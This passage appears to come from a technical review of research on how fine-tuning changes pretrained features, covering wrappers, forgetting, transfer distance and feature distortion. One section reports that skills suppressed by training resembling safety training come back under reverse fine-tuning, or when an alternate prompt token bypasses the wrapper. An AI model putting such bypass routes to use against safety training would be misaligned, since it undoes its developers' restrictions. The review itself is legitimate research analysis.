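To test whether the representation was the cause, Yang and Park trained two poor models to imitate the fifth-layer activations of a good one, and continued this training during fine-tuning. The two models' test accuracy rose to 0.28 and 0.27, but stayed at about 0.07 when they imitated the good model's outputs instead. When Yang and Park penalised changes to the representation in all 278 models, accuracy on the training task came to range from 0.10 to 0.86, and only models with good representations still learned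 it well. Some models could therefore learn the task with little change to their features while others could not, even though all had seen the same pretraining data.

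## Small models whose capabilities are known in advance

Yang and Park could not tell in advance which of their models would represent the cities usefully. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* by choosing which skill to give small transformers before fine-tuning them. They also controlled how the fine-tuning task related to that skill. They concluded that fine-tuning rarely changes the old skill much and usually just adds a "wrapper" around it.

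### Capabilities, relevance and wrappers

Jain and colleagues divide every input into an identifier, which specifies the capability the model should use, and the data that the capability works on. If a model has to count the letter a in a string, the instruction is the identifier and the string is the data. A capability C is a function f_C from data to answers. A model possesses C if, for every input with C's identifier, a linear readout of some layer's activations gives the value of f_C on the input's data.

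Under this definition, a model can have a capability that never shows in its output, because the capability only has to be readable from a middle layer. The definition also allows a new readout after fine-tuning, so a capability counts as surviving if its features have only rotated. In the help desk example, French survived in this sense because a retrained probe could still detect it.

Relevance describes how well an old capability C serves the new task. Suppose fine-tuning can turn f_C into g∘f_C, which applies another function g to the old answer, and the result fits every fine-tuning example. C is strongly relevant if g∘f_C is also correct on the whole distribution that the examples came from, and weakly relevant otherwise. For continuing a film review in the same tone, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because it fails on "definitely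 not bad". Jain and colleagues call g a wrapper when C is weakly relevant and they can locate g in particular neurons or layers.

### Counting a, then counting b

Jain and colleagues' first method replaces pretraining with Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into transformer weights, so the experimenter knows what every part of the network does. They compiled a three-block transformer that counts the letter a, then fine-tuned it to count b.

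The second method, which is closer to practice, uses transformers with about 3 million weights, trained on strings of a, b and c from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that repeatedly replace one symbol with several others. Each prompt began with tokens that specified a task and a letter, for example to count the a's among the last 40 letters. Pretraining mixed five kinds of counting and indexing tasks, and fine-tuning used only counting b's.

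They also planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data by altering some strings so that b occurred exactly once more than a. A model can always get the right answer on these strings by counting a and adding 1, but this method fails on ordinary strings. They altered 0, 50, 80 or 100% of the strings.

They varied how close the new task was to pretraining by making 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting prompts in pretraining about b. They fine-tuned at two main learning rates, which the appendix gives as 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, and the pretraining rate was 10⁻³. The table shows accuracy on ordinary strings after 10,000 steps at the higher fine-tuning rate. Before fine-tuning, all the models had 200,000 steps of pretraining and were almost perfect at counting a.

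| Pretraining prompts about b | Fine-tuning strings with the shortcut | Counts b, before | Counts b, after | Counts a, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | none | 27% | 100% | 10% |
| 0.1% | all | 27% | 0% | 18% |
| 10% | none | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| 10% | all | 100% | 4% | 14% |
| 30% | none | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 30% | all | 100% | 20% | 41% |

Without the shortcut, the results seem to fit the common hypothesis, since the old skill suffers most when the new task was rare in pretraining. With the shortcut in every string, the first model got every altered string right and every ordinary one wrong, as it would if it counted a and added 1. The other models lost most of their earlier ability to count b. Both methods give the right answer on altered strings, so fine-tuning on those strings did not train the models to keep the methods separate. A lower learning rate reduced this loss, and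 the model with 30% exposure then still counted b correctly 74% of the time.

### Finding the old skill

The last column of the table shows only that the models stopped giving the right count of a. To find out whether they still computed it, Jain and colleagues first tried deleting neurons. They multiplied each neuron's weights by the gradient of the loss on counting a, which estimates how much that loss would fall if the neuron were removed, and deleted the neurons with the highest values. In models that had rarely seen b and had trained at the lower rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and damaged the ability to count b. In the compiled model, removing a single weight raised accuracy on a by over 60%. Deleting parts of a network is unlikely to create an ability to count, so these models must still have been computing the count of a.

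Whether they found a removable wrapper depended on the learning rate and on how much of the training data contained the shortcut. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, they found one with or without the shortcut in the data. At 10⁻⁵, they found one only when the data contained the shortcut, and at 10⁻⁴, only when every string contained it.

Linear probes gave similar results. Jain and colleagues trained a new probe on each block's output, and the probes usually predicted the count of *a* about as accurately as they did in the pretrained model. Accuracy dropped only when *b* had been rare in pretraining and they used the higher of the two learning rates.

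The compiled model allows a more direct check, because its attention pattern shows which letters it uses. Before fine-tuning, every position attended to the a's, and this did not change after fine-tuning at a low learning rate. At a medium rate without the shortcut, the model also attended to the b's. When every string contained the shortcut, it still attended to the a's even at the highest rate.

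In a second compiled task, the feature and its readout are in different blocks. The model sorts the letters of a string in its first block and reads out the fifth largest in its third, and fine-tuning trains it to output a letter of a different rank. At the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, fine-tuning changed only the readout, and accuracy on the new task reached 91%. The higher rates all disrupted the sorting, and accuracy was 29% at 10⁻³, 53% at 10⁻² and 99% at 10⁻¹. The task and data were the same each time, so the learning rate alone determined whether the model kept the sorting.

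### Training the models back

In reverse fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues trained the fine-tuned grammar models to count *a* again. Accuracy recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps when the old capability was strongly relevant, and in about 3,000 when it was weakly relevant. A baseline model that had learned to count *b* in pretraining and was learning to count *a* for the first time needed 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate.

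The gap between 1,000 and 4,500 steps is strong evidence that at least part of the old skill survived. The gap between 3,000 and 4,500 is much weaker evidence. It comes from the poorly matched case, where the common hypothesis predicts the most change and the probes had also found some loss. Removing a wrapper from a perfectly preserved skill should take fewer than 3,000 steps, so fine-tuning had probably also damaged the skill to some extent.

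Two variations looked more like safety training. In one, Jain and colleagues trained models to give the number of b's whenever a prompt asked for a's, so that the old skill was penalised. Reverse fine-tuning restored that skill about as efficiently as before. In the other, pretraining used three different tokens that all meant "count", two of which appeared only with the letter a. Fine-tuning used the third. Afterwards the model failed to count a's when the prompt contained the third token, but if b had been common enough in pretraining, using either of the other tokens bypassed the wrapper and the model counted a's perfectly.

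Recovery failed in one case. After the compiled model was fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻¹, further training at a low rate did not restore its attention to the a's, though it did after fine-tuning at 10⁻².

### A deleted story feature

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on language models with 91 million weights, trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each story comes with an instruction that lists features such as dialogue, a bad ending or a twist. They tried to remove the ability to write twists in three ways:

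- Filtering: fine-tuning on stories without twists.
- Filtering with relabelling: also changing the label "foreshadowing" to "twist", so that the instruction came to mean something else.
- Filtering with false requests: also adding "twist" to the instructions of stories that had none.

They then trained the models on stories with twists. The control, which had seen no twists in pretraining, learned to write them from the same data. The table gives the share of generated stories that a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier labeled as containing a twist. The classifier was right 92% of the time on held-out stories. The three treated models had been trained at the higher learning rate.

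| Steps of training on twists | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering with relabelling | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering with false requests | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Control without twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone left so many twists that their quick return means little. The last two rows, which start level, give the most informative comparison. After 30 steps, the model that had previously learned about twists was well ahead, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. The samples seem to have been small, since nearly all the percentages are multiples of a sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per figure. If so, the lead at 30 steps was four stories.

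The other measurements give stronger evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the loss on stories with twists fell to a level the control never reached. Probes could still detect twists almost as well as before fine-tuning, especially at the lower learning rate, and much better than they could in the control.

### Distance, overlap and shortcuts

In the counting experiments, fine-tuning on a poorly matched task often produced a wrapper instead of the repurposing that the common hypothesis predicts, because the old count plus 1 fit the fine-tuning data well enough. Substantially changing the old computation required a higher learning rate and, in most cases, data without a perfect shortcut. Whether a network rewrites a feature therefore depends on whether some simple use of that feature already fits the training examples, which can happen even when the feature is wrong for the new task.

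The same experiments help to separate data distance from feature overlap. Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned models after only 50,000 steps of pretraining, rather than 200,000. When 10% of the counting prompts in pretraining had asked about b, the 50,000-step models counted b correctly only 16% of the time before fine-tuning, while the 200,000-step models were almost perfect. The distance between pretraining and fine-tuning data was the same for both groups. After the same fine-tuning without a shortcut, both counted b almost perfectly, but accuracy on a was 11% in the 50,000-step models and 85% in the 200,000-step models. This favours the feature-overlap version of the hypothesis, though longer pretraining may also have made the old skill more robust.

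In the 200,000-step models, "close" mostly meant that the model could already do the new task. When b appeared in 10% or 30% of the prompts, the model had nothing left to learn, so fine-tuning on data without a shortcut unsurprisingly changed little. No experiment used a task that was new to the model but easy to express with its existing features.

### How long the old features last

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, fine-tuned for up to 10 million steps, whereas Jain and colleagues stopped after 10,000. Their transformers learned a grammar in which each symbol expands into a pair of lower-level symbols. Four levels of expansion turn a single top-level symbol into a string of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. For fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues deleted three of the six and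 generated strings from the rest.

The fine-tuning data in this task is far from the pretraining data, but it contains nothing new to represent, because the model learned all of its rules during pretraining. Generating a string takes 15 expansions, so only one pretraining string in 2¹⁵, or 32,768, would have avoided the deleted rules by chance. The KL divergence of the fine-tuning data from the pretraining data is therefore 15·ln 2, or about 10.4 nats.

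The share of deleted rules in the models' own output soon fell from half to almost zero. But when a deleted expansion appeared earlier in the text, the models still represented it like its kept synonyms and predicted the next token nearly as well as possible. This ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training.

The two stages had different causes. Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps its direction, a weight moves about η·t in t steps, so the number of steps needed to move a given distance is proportional to 1/η. If the direction fluctuates at random, most steps cancel and the distance grows only as η·√t, so the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/η². Over a tenfold range of learning rates, the number of steps before the output changed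 scaled as 1/η, and the number before representations were lost scaled as 1/η². Dividing the learning rate by 10 should therefore delay the change in output tenfold and the loss of representations a hundredfold, which may partly explain why Jain and colleagues found intact skills mainly at low learning rates.

Training settings mattered here too. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, could make the features disappear sooner. Pulling the weights towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented their disappearance. Neither affected how quickly the model's output changed.

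Luo and colleagues also ran a relearning test on a single network. Between the two stages, it recovered the deleted rules at the three higher levels much faster than a new network learned them. After the second stage, it kept this advantage only at the top level. Relearning slowed before the probes found any loss, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable, and relearning had to reverse this too. Slow recovery in a reverse fine-tuning test can therefore result from strong suppression as well as from damaged features.

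The same order of events occurred in an eight-layer model that had learned English and French and was then trained on English alone. It stopped producing French well before step 100, and its representations of French deteriorated only after that point. In code models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, this delay between losing an ability and losing the representations behind it appeared only in limited cases.

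These results support the wrapper idea but indicate that it holds only for a limited time. They also show a kind of feature loss that the common hypothesis leaves out, in which random drift gradually degrades features that the new data do not use, even though the new task does not require them to change.

Old knowledge can also reappear without reverse fine-tuning. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), transformers learned the biographies of two groups of invented people, A and B, and then trained only on new people. When the new facts overlapped with those of both groups, recall of A and B declined slowly and steadily. When they overlapped only with B, recall of A collapsed, partly returned while training continued on the same new facts, and then slowly declined.

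A two-layer model reproduces this when the answers for A come from one half of the vocabulary and those for B and the new people come from the other. Early in fine-tuning, all the new examples raise the probability of the same half. Because the representations of different people share a component, those of the people learned earlier shift in that direction too. The network then rescales every activation to a fixed length, so as the shift grows, the part specific to each person shrinks. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, the shift interferes with those as well, and training reduces it.

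When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift in a transformer, the collapse disappeared. Such a shift is neither reweighting nor repurposing, because the facts keep their positions relative to one another. CKA cannot detect this shift before the rescaling step, because its formula subtracts the mean activation.

### What pretraining leaves for later training

Later experiments support Jain and colleagues' conclusion that exposure during pretraining determines what a model can reuse. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million weights on artificial word problems. They controlled the number of arithmetic operations in each problem and the setting of its story, such as a zoo or a school. They later trained the models with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers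 and receives a reward for correct ones.

In one experiment, the pretraining data included problems of 2 to 20 operations in one setting but only the simplest problems in a second. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill to it. At 1%, the skill transferred even for problems with 20 operations. These thresholds resemble those in the counting task, where 0.1% was too little and 10% was enough, but the percentages are hard to compare because the amounts of data differ so much.

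Zhang and colleagues also found gains that seem to go beyond a wrapper around existing capabilities. They pretrained models on problems of up to 10 operations and measured how many problems a model could solve at least once in 128 attempts. Further practice on problems within that range did not increase the number. Practice on problems of 11 to 14 operations increased it, even for problems of 15 to 20 operations that the pretrained model had almost never solved. The models may have solved these by combining operations from pretraining in longer chains. The experiment measured only answers and written reasoning steps, so it doesn't show whether any internal feature changed.

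They also added mid-training, an intermediate stage that uses the pretraining objective on data closer to the final task. With the same total computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone. If the closeness of the earlier training data to the final task is what matters, developers can increase it by adding a stage like this.

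The length of pretraining matters in a similar way. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, pretrained on human chess games and then trained on chess puzzles. It also checks the results on mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. Checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster under reinforcement learning and reached higher final performance.

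The order of the pretraining data can affect what fine-tuning disturbs. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) taught two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last letter of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. They pretrained some models on an equal mixture of the two tasks throughout, and others on a 90:10 mixture that gradually became 50:50. They then fine-tuned the models to refuse one task and keep doing the other.

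Models from the uneven schedule mostly refused only the intended task, while those from the even schedule also refused much of the other task early in fine-tuning. The difference came from the pretrained circuits. Disabling the second attention layer in the evenly trained models reduced accuracy to 52% on copying the first letter and 43% on copying the last. In the unevenly trained models, it reduced accuracy to 2% on copying the first letter but left it at 99% on copying the last. The comparison is imperfect because only 22 of the 100 evenly trained models learned both tasks well enough to include, while all 100 unevenly trained models did.

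Bruijns and colleagues transferred activations between runs and found that refusal in these models ran through the same components that had performed the original tasks, rather than through a separate part added on top. A change can thus build on an old circuit and still spread to every other task that uses it. The counting experiments were less suited to reveal this because they focused on one old skill at a time.

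### What toy tasks leave out

The models in these experiments have few skills, and the experimenter usually gives each skill a clear signal. In the grammar experiments, a token at the start of the prompt specifies which letter to count, so a wrapper has an obvious trigger. Requests to a large language model seldom show so clearly which skill they call for. A network that tracks a handful of letters also has little need for superposition, so its features are less likely to interfere with one another.

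*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to copy, reverse and sort digits and to do modular addition. The paper reports that the gradients for different tasks lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces of the weights, yet training on one task could still ruin performance on another. Low overlap between weight updates is therefore poor evidence that an old skill will survive new training.

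The planted shortcut is also artificial. It was exact, simple and often present in every example, and the clearest wrappers appeared under those conditions. Real fine-tuning data contain many partial shortcuts, and nobody knows how often one of them is good enough for a network to fit the data without changing its features.

Relearning tests on larger systems provide some of the missing evidence. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trains robot controllers on one task after another and then retrains them on earlier tasks. A pretrained model regained its best performance in less than 10% of the original training steps, while a model without pretraining often needed at least as many steps as the first time. This difference is larger than the one between 3,000 and 4,500 steps in the counting task, but the two controllers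 are different models, so pretraining may not explain all of it.

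## Experiments that vary the distance between tasks

Researchers rarely know which features a larger network acquired in pretraining, but they can choose the fine-tuning task. Many experiments therefore use tasks that differ increasingly from the pretraining data and measure how much the network changes.

The approach goes back to *How Transferable Are Features in Deep Neural Networks?* by Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014). They split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into two halves. They trained a network on one half, copied its lower layers into a new network, froze them and trained the rest on the other half. The lowest layers transferred almost perfectly and the higher ones less well. Performance dropped more when one half contained natural objects and the other man-made ones. *What Is Being Transferred in Transfer Learning?* by Neyshabur,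 Sedghi and Zhang (2020) cut the new task's images into blocks and shuffled them, which destroys the objects but keeps colours and textures. Pretraining still helped, so part of its benefit comes from low-level statistics like these.

Frozen layers show whether old features are useful for a new task, but not whether training would have changed them.

### Layer by layer in image models

Goerttler and Obermayer (2022), in *Similarity of Pre-trained and Fine-tuned Representations*, measured that change directly. They pretrained a small network with four convolutional blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and then fine-tuned it on 5,000 images at a time. The nearest task used new CIFAR-10 images with every label shifted by the same amount, so class 3 might become class 4. A more distant task used SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. In other tasks, they made some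 or all of the CIFAR-10 labels random, so the network could fit the random labels only by memorising individual images. For each task, they computed the CKA between each layer's activations before and after fine-tuning.

The early layers changed little on shifted labels, more on house numbers and most on random labels. After training on completely random labels, the network's activations were more similar to the untrained network's than to the pretrained network's. Goerttler and Obermayer conclude that the network had unlearned structure it could not use.

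Feature overlap fits this order better than data distance or label accuracy. A network can handle shifted labels by reordering its outputs, and house numbers presumably share edges and shapes with other photographs, but features that group similar images together don't help it memorise arbitrary labels. Data distance does not explain the order, because the random-label task used the same kind of photographs as pretraining, while house numbers look quite different. Nor does label accuracy, since a random label is still right one time in ten and a shifted label is never right.

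Every task used the same number of images and the same optimiser settings. But the text gives no step counts, and random labels take longer to fit, so the random-label runs may have kept changing the network after the others had settled. The effect of random labels also depends on the network's starting point. When an untrained network learned random labels, its early layers changed less than they did on real labels, and most of the memorising happened in the last layer.

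### From CT scans to MRI

In *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks*, Jiang and Veeraraghavan (2026) kept the task the same and changed the kind of image. They pretrained networks on 10,412 CT scans, using nine methods that need no human labels. They fine-tuned the networks to outline organs or lung tumours, either in other CT scans or in MRI scans. CT scanners use X-rays and MRI scanners use magnetic fields and radio waves, so the same tissue can look bright in one and dark in the other.

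Jiang and Veeraraghavan compared several pretraining methods, the most accurate of which trained a network partly to fill in hidden parts of scans. When they fine-tuned this network on CT, CKA stayed high in the lower and middle layers, and the features changed mainly in layers 13 and 14. When they fine-tuned it on MRI, the features changed a lot at every layer, as they did with the other pretraining methods.

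Accuracy did not fall correspondingly. The Dice score measures how well the network's outline overlaps the correct one, from 0 to 1. The same network scored 0.80 on organs in CT and 0.79 in MRI. On lung tumours, it scored 0.72 in CT and 0.79 in MRI. A large change in features can therefore accompany good transfer. The tumour scores are only roughly comparable, because the MRI test set had 17 cases and tumours may be easier to see in MRI.

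The organ comparison used 40 training cases of each kind, while the tumour comparison used 100 CT cases and 64 MRI cases. Early stopping could end the runs at different points, so training length was not strictly equal. The only measure of distance was the type of scanner.

The pretraining method and the number of fine-tuning cases also affected how much the networks changed. With only 5 or 10 CT cases, networks from two of the other pretraining methods changed much more than the best one, although all had seen the same scans in pretraining. In the MRI organ task, the lower and middle layers of the best network stayed closer to their pretrained state with 40 cases than with 5 or 10, even though the schedule allowed more training steps with 40. By contrast, in the linear networks of Tahir and colleagues, more data always turned the feature further.

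### Attempts to put a number on distance

In *TLDChoiceNet*, Ning and Braza (2026) kept the fine-tuning task fixed and varied the pretraining data. They pretrained a small convolutional network on pictures of plant diseases or of birds, then fine-tuned it to recognise plant leaves. Every run used 15,000 pretraining images, 1,000 fine-tuning images and 15 passes through the data in each stage. The weights changed less during fine-tuning, and CKA stayed higher, after pretraining on plant diseases than after pretraining on birds. This agrees with the common hypothesis, but Ning and Braza froze the first two convolutional blocks, so the experiment can't show whether early features would have changed.

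The distance measure uses the mean, skewness and kurtosis of the pixel values, which describe how brightness is distributed but not what the pictures show. Distance explained 89% of the variation in accuracy across nine pretraining sets. But the nine results form two clusters, with accuracies of 84% to 89% after pretraining on plant diseases and 15% to 26% after pretraining on birds, so any measure that separates plants from birds would explain much of the variation. Among the three plant sets, the most distant one gave the highest accuracy. The gap between the clusters is also hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which reports that pretraining on a similar source improved accuracy over random initial weights by only about 15 percentage points.

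In *Understanding the Transfer Limits of Vision Foundation Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied two models pretrained mainly on prostate MRI. ProFound had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of scans, and ProViCNet had learned to distinguish image patches with the help of doctors' annotations. For each of five new tasks, they report a "distance to pretraining", which is the maximum mean discrepancy between the model's features before and after fine-tuning. This statistic is zero if the two sets of features have the same distribution. It measures how much the features drifted during fine-tuning, so it isn't an independent measure of how distant the task was.

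The results still suggest that how close a task is to pretraining depends on the model. Correcting distorted scans produced almost no drift in ProFound (0.006) but a lot in ProViCNet (0.78), while outlining tumours produced a lot in ProFound (0.54) and almost none in ProViCNet (0.005). Each task used the same scans for both models, and both had trained on prostate images, so the difference probably comes from what each model had learned to do with such images.

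Tasks with less drift also showed a larger advantage over specialised models (a correlation stronger than −0.8), but each correlation rests on only five tasks, with different loss functions and between 330 and 555 training cases. Huang and colleagues also state that they froze ProFound's encoder, which should have made drift impossible, and they report the same classification gain and the same segmentation gain for both models. I would not rely on these figures until these inconsistencies are resolved.

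### How a new output layer distorts old features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains why fine-tuning can change features that already suit the new task perfectly. A new task usually has different classes, so developers replace the output layer with one whose weights are random or zero. Full fine-tuning then trains this layer and the features together. The alternative, linear probing, is to freeze the features and train only the output layer.

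A small example shows the difference. A network receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1. Its output is this feature multiplied by a readout v, which starts at 0. The right answer in the new task is x₁ + x₂, so setting v to 1 would solve it. In every fine-tuning example, x₂ is 0.

If only the readout trains, v rises to 1 and the network gives the correct output for every input, including those where x₂ is not 0. In full fine-tuning, b₂ never changes, because x₂ is always 0 in the fine-tuning data, but b₁ grows along with v. Training stops when v·b₁ = 1. If both layers learn at the same small rate, v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1, so training ends with b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79.

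The network now fits every training example, but on an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of 1. The feature has turned by only 7 degrees, but the readout has adapted to a feature that grew in one direction and not the other. Fine-tuning changed the feature even though feature overlap was complete and reweighting would have been enough.

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. When the pretrained features are good and the new output layer starts far from the right one, full fine-tuning produces errors on inputs outside the span of the training inputs. These errors are present throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove them. Their remedy is to train the output layer first and then the whole network. In the example, v would already be 1 when full fine-tuning began, so the training error would be zero and b₁ wouldn't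 change.

They tested this on image classifiers. The table averages accuracy over six test sets that resemble the fine-tuning data and ten that differ from it, for example by containing paintings instead of sketches.

| Training method | Similar test data | Different test data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Output layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

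Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better on similar data and 7 points worse on different data. Three of the ten test sets account for most of the 7-point gap, and the median difference was 4.5 points. Full fine-tuning did better on two sets, both designed to closely replicate the original data.

The relevant distance here is between the fine-tuning data and the test data. Kumar and colleagues inferred it from how the test sets had been made rather than measuring it. The training methods are easier to compare than the test sets because all the methods used the same data, and training the output layer first added little computation.

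Measurements of how far the features moved only partly support the theory. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features by an average of 0.0188 for images like the training data and 0.0167 for images unlike it. In the linear theory, features outside the span of the training data don't move, but here the features of the unlike images moved almost as far as the others. Training the output layer first reduced both averages to about 0.001, which is stronger evidence that the new output layer causes much of the movement.

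Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, found the opposite pattern of movement in the features of a model pretrained to predict the forces between atoms. They fine-tuned it to predict properties of molecules and held out molecules with extreme values for testing. Across eight properties, fine-tuning beat training from scratch by 17.8% on ordinary molecules but by only 5.6% on extreme ones. For one property, the Wasserstein distance between the features before and after fine-tuning was 3.75 on ordinary molecules and 6.54 on extreme ones. Poor results on unfamiliar inputs can therefore accompany either more movement or less. When they continued to train the model on its pretraining task during fine-tuning, the distances fell to 1.49 and 1.97, and the gain on extreme molecules rose to 17.1%.

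### Classes missing from the fine-tuning data

Kumar and colleagues mostly tested models on classes from the fine-tuning data in styles that were absent from it. Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, tested the reverse case, where the style was in the fine-tuning data but the classes were not. They took classifiers that could already recognize every class, fine-tuned them on about half of the classes in a new style, such as sketches, and tested them on all the classes in that style. On two variants of ImageNet, average accuracy on the classes left out of fine-tuning fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

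The features had not deteriorated. To test the features separately, Mai and colleagues assigned each image to the class with the nearest average feature vector, computed from held-out images. By this method, accuracy on the absent classes rose from 32.5% to 50.5% on the ImageNet variants and from 73.7% to 75.8% on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four styles.

Classifying with new class averages is like retraining a probe, which can succeed even when features have rotated away from the old readout. But the network's own output layer, when restricted to the absent classes, was at least as accurate as before fine-tuning, so these features and their readout still matched.

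Accuracy on the absent classes fell because the fine-tuned network gave the other classes higher scores on almost every image. Fine-tuning had never rewarded it for choosing an absent class. Adding one constant to the scores of all the absent classes raised accuracy on them from 3.5% to 47.6%, though the constant was chosen using the test data. Two methods that need no images of absent classes reached 30.5% and 54.0%. They worked less well on Office-Home, where they reached 44.9% and 63.1%, both below the 65.5% measured before fine-tuning.

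Mai and colleagues explain the improvement with a formula that also underlies the result of Kumar and colleagues. In a two-layer linear network, one training step changes the features of an input x by a weighted sum over the training examples, where each example's weight is proportional to its inner product with x. A sketch from a class missing from the training data still resembles the training sketches, so its features change with theirs and also adapt to sketches. Inputs unlike any training example keep their old features while the readout changes. Feature changes help the other inputs if the correction that suits the training examples also suits them.

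To increase the distance, Mai and colleagues fine-tuned only on dogs, mammals or animals, leaving out classes such as trucks and televisions. They report smaller gains than with a random split, but no catastrophic forgetting. The three groups contained 118, 218 and 398 classes, so the variety of the training data changed along with the distance.

The training method again affected the outcome. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the result held over a thousandfold range of learning rates, but with Adam and similar optimisers it held only at small ones. Freezing the output layer lowered the nearest-average accuracy for absent classes to 69.5% on Office-Home. Mai and colleagues suggest that this is because a network with a frozen output layer can suppress the absent classes only by changing its features.

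### Forgetting at intermediate similarity

The most different tasks do the most harm in the single-feature linear network, but not in larger networks.

Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on one task and then on another. They controlled the distance between the tasks by blending images and labels from the second with those from the first, in proportions from 0 (only the first task) to 1 (only the second). The networks forgot the first task most at intermediate proportions. They used the same training procedure throughout, usually with 30 passes through the data per task.

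The result resolved an apparent conflict between Ramasesh and colleagues' other experiments. A network that had learned to distinguish two animals, or two objects, forgot less when the second task was similar. But when a network had learned two animals and two objects together, it forgot less about the classes that were dissimilar to the second task. They argue that only the second network had needed to represent animals and objects differently, so the supposedly dissimilar task was still moderately close for the first network.

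One experiment tested this by adding a third class of miscellaneous images to the first task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently. The network then forgot less of the first task. The two main tasks were the same with and without the extra class, so the distance between their data can't explain the improvement.

A model with frozen features accounts for the peak. If only the readout changes, one step of training on a new example x′ changes the output for an old example x by

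−η · (g(x)·g(x′)) · e,

where g gives the feature vector, e is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output on x′, and η is the learning rate. Very different tasks produce large errors, but their feature vectors hardly overlap. Nearly identical tasks overlap strongly but produce small errors.

Suppose a network outputs 1 for an old example, and a new example has an overlap of c with the old one. Before training on the new example, the network outputs c for it. Let the correct output be 2c − 1, which is 1 at full overlap and −1 at no overlap. The error is then 1 − c, and fitting the new example exactly lowers the old example's output by c(1 − c). This drop is zero when c is 0 or 1 and largest, at 0.25, when c is 0.5.

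In the real networks, features did change, mostly in the upper layers. Resetting those layers to their earlier values recovered much of the accuracy on the first task, while resetting the lower layers helped far less. Ramasesh and colleagues also found that training a new output layer alone for a few passes reduced forgetting, as Kumar and colleagues' account would predict.

Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same peak when they trained a "student" network to imitate one "teacher" network and then another. The student has a separate readout for each teacher, and training of the first readout stops after the switch, so only changes in the student's features can cause forgetting of the first task. They measured similarity as the cosine between the two teachers' feature directions. Each run used a fresh random example at every step and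 switched tasks at the same point, so neither the amount of data nor the training length varied with distance.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the peak occurs because the student has a harder time separating the two teachers' directions when they partly agree. Their student has two neurons and each teacher has one. The student can use one neuron for each teacher if the directions are perpendicular, or the same feature for both if they are identical.

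They then varied the similarity of the features and of the readouts independently in wider networks. For example, telling odd digits from even ones can use the same features as telling small digits from large ones, but with a different readout. Counting blue squares and counting red circles requires different features but can use the same readout. Forgetting at the end of training was lowest when the features and readouts were both identical. Peak forgetting during training, however, was lowest when the features were perpendicular and the readouts identical. Two experimenters could therefore rank the same pairs of tasks differently if they measured forgetting at different times.

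### Teaching a language model new facts

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) studied a similar kind of interference in language models. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, an open model, on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Accuracy on other facts the model had known fell about 15 percentage points from its peak, but did not fall when they used only known facts.

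They then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), combined pieces of real city names. Others, such as Loc_fcfb46ee, were random identifiers. The number and kind of facts and the training procedure were the same for both, and the model learned all the new facts in either case. With a million facts, accuracy on known facts fell by 39 points after training on city-like names and by at most 4 points after training on identifiers.

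In two intermediate conditions, Kaplan and colleagues replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they measured the average cosine similarity between the model's last-layer representations of the invented places and of real cities. The table shows the results with 10,000 new facts.

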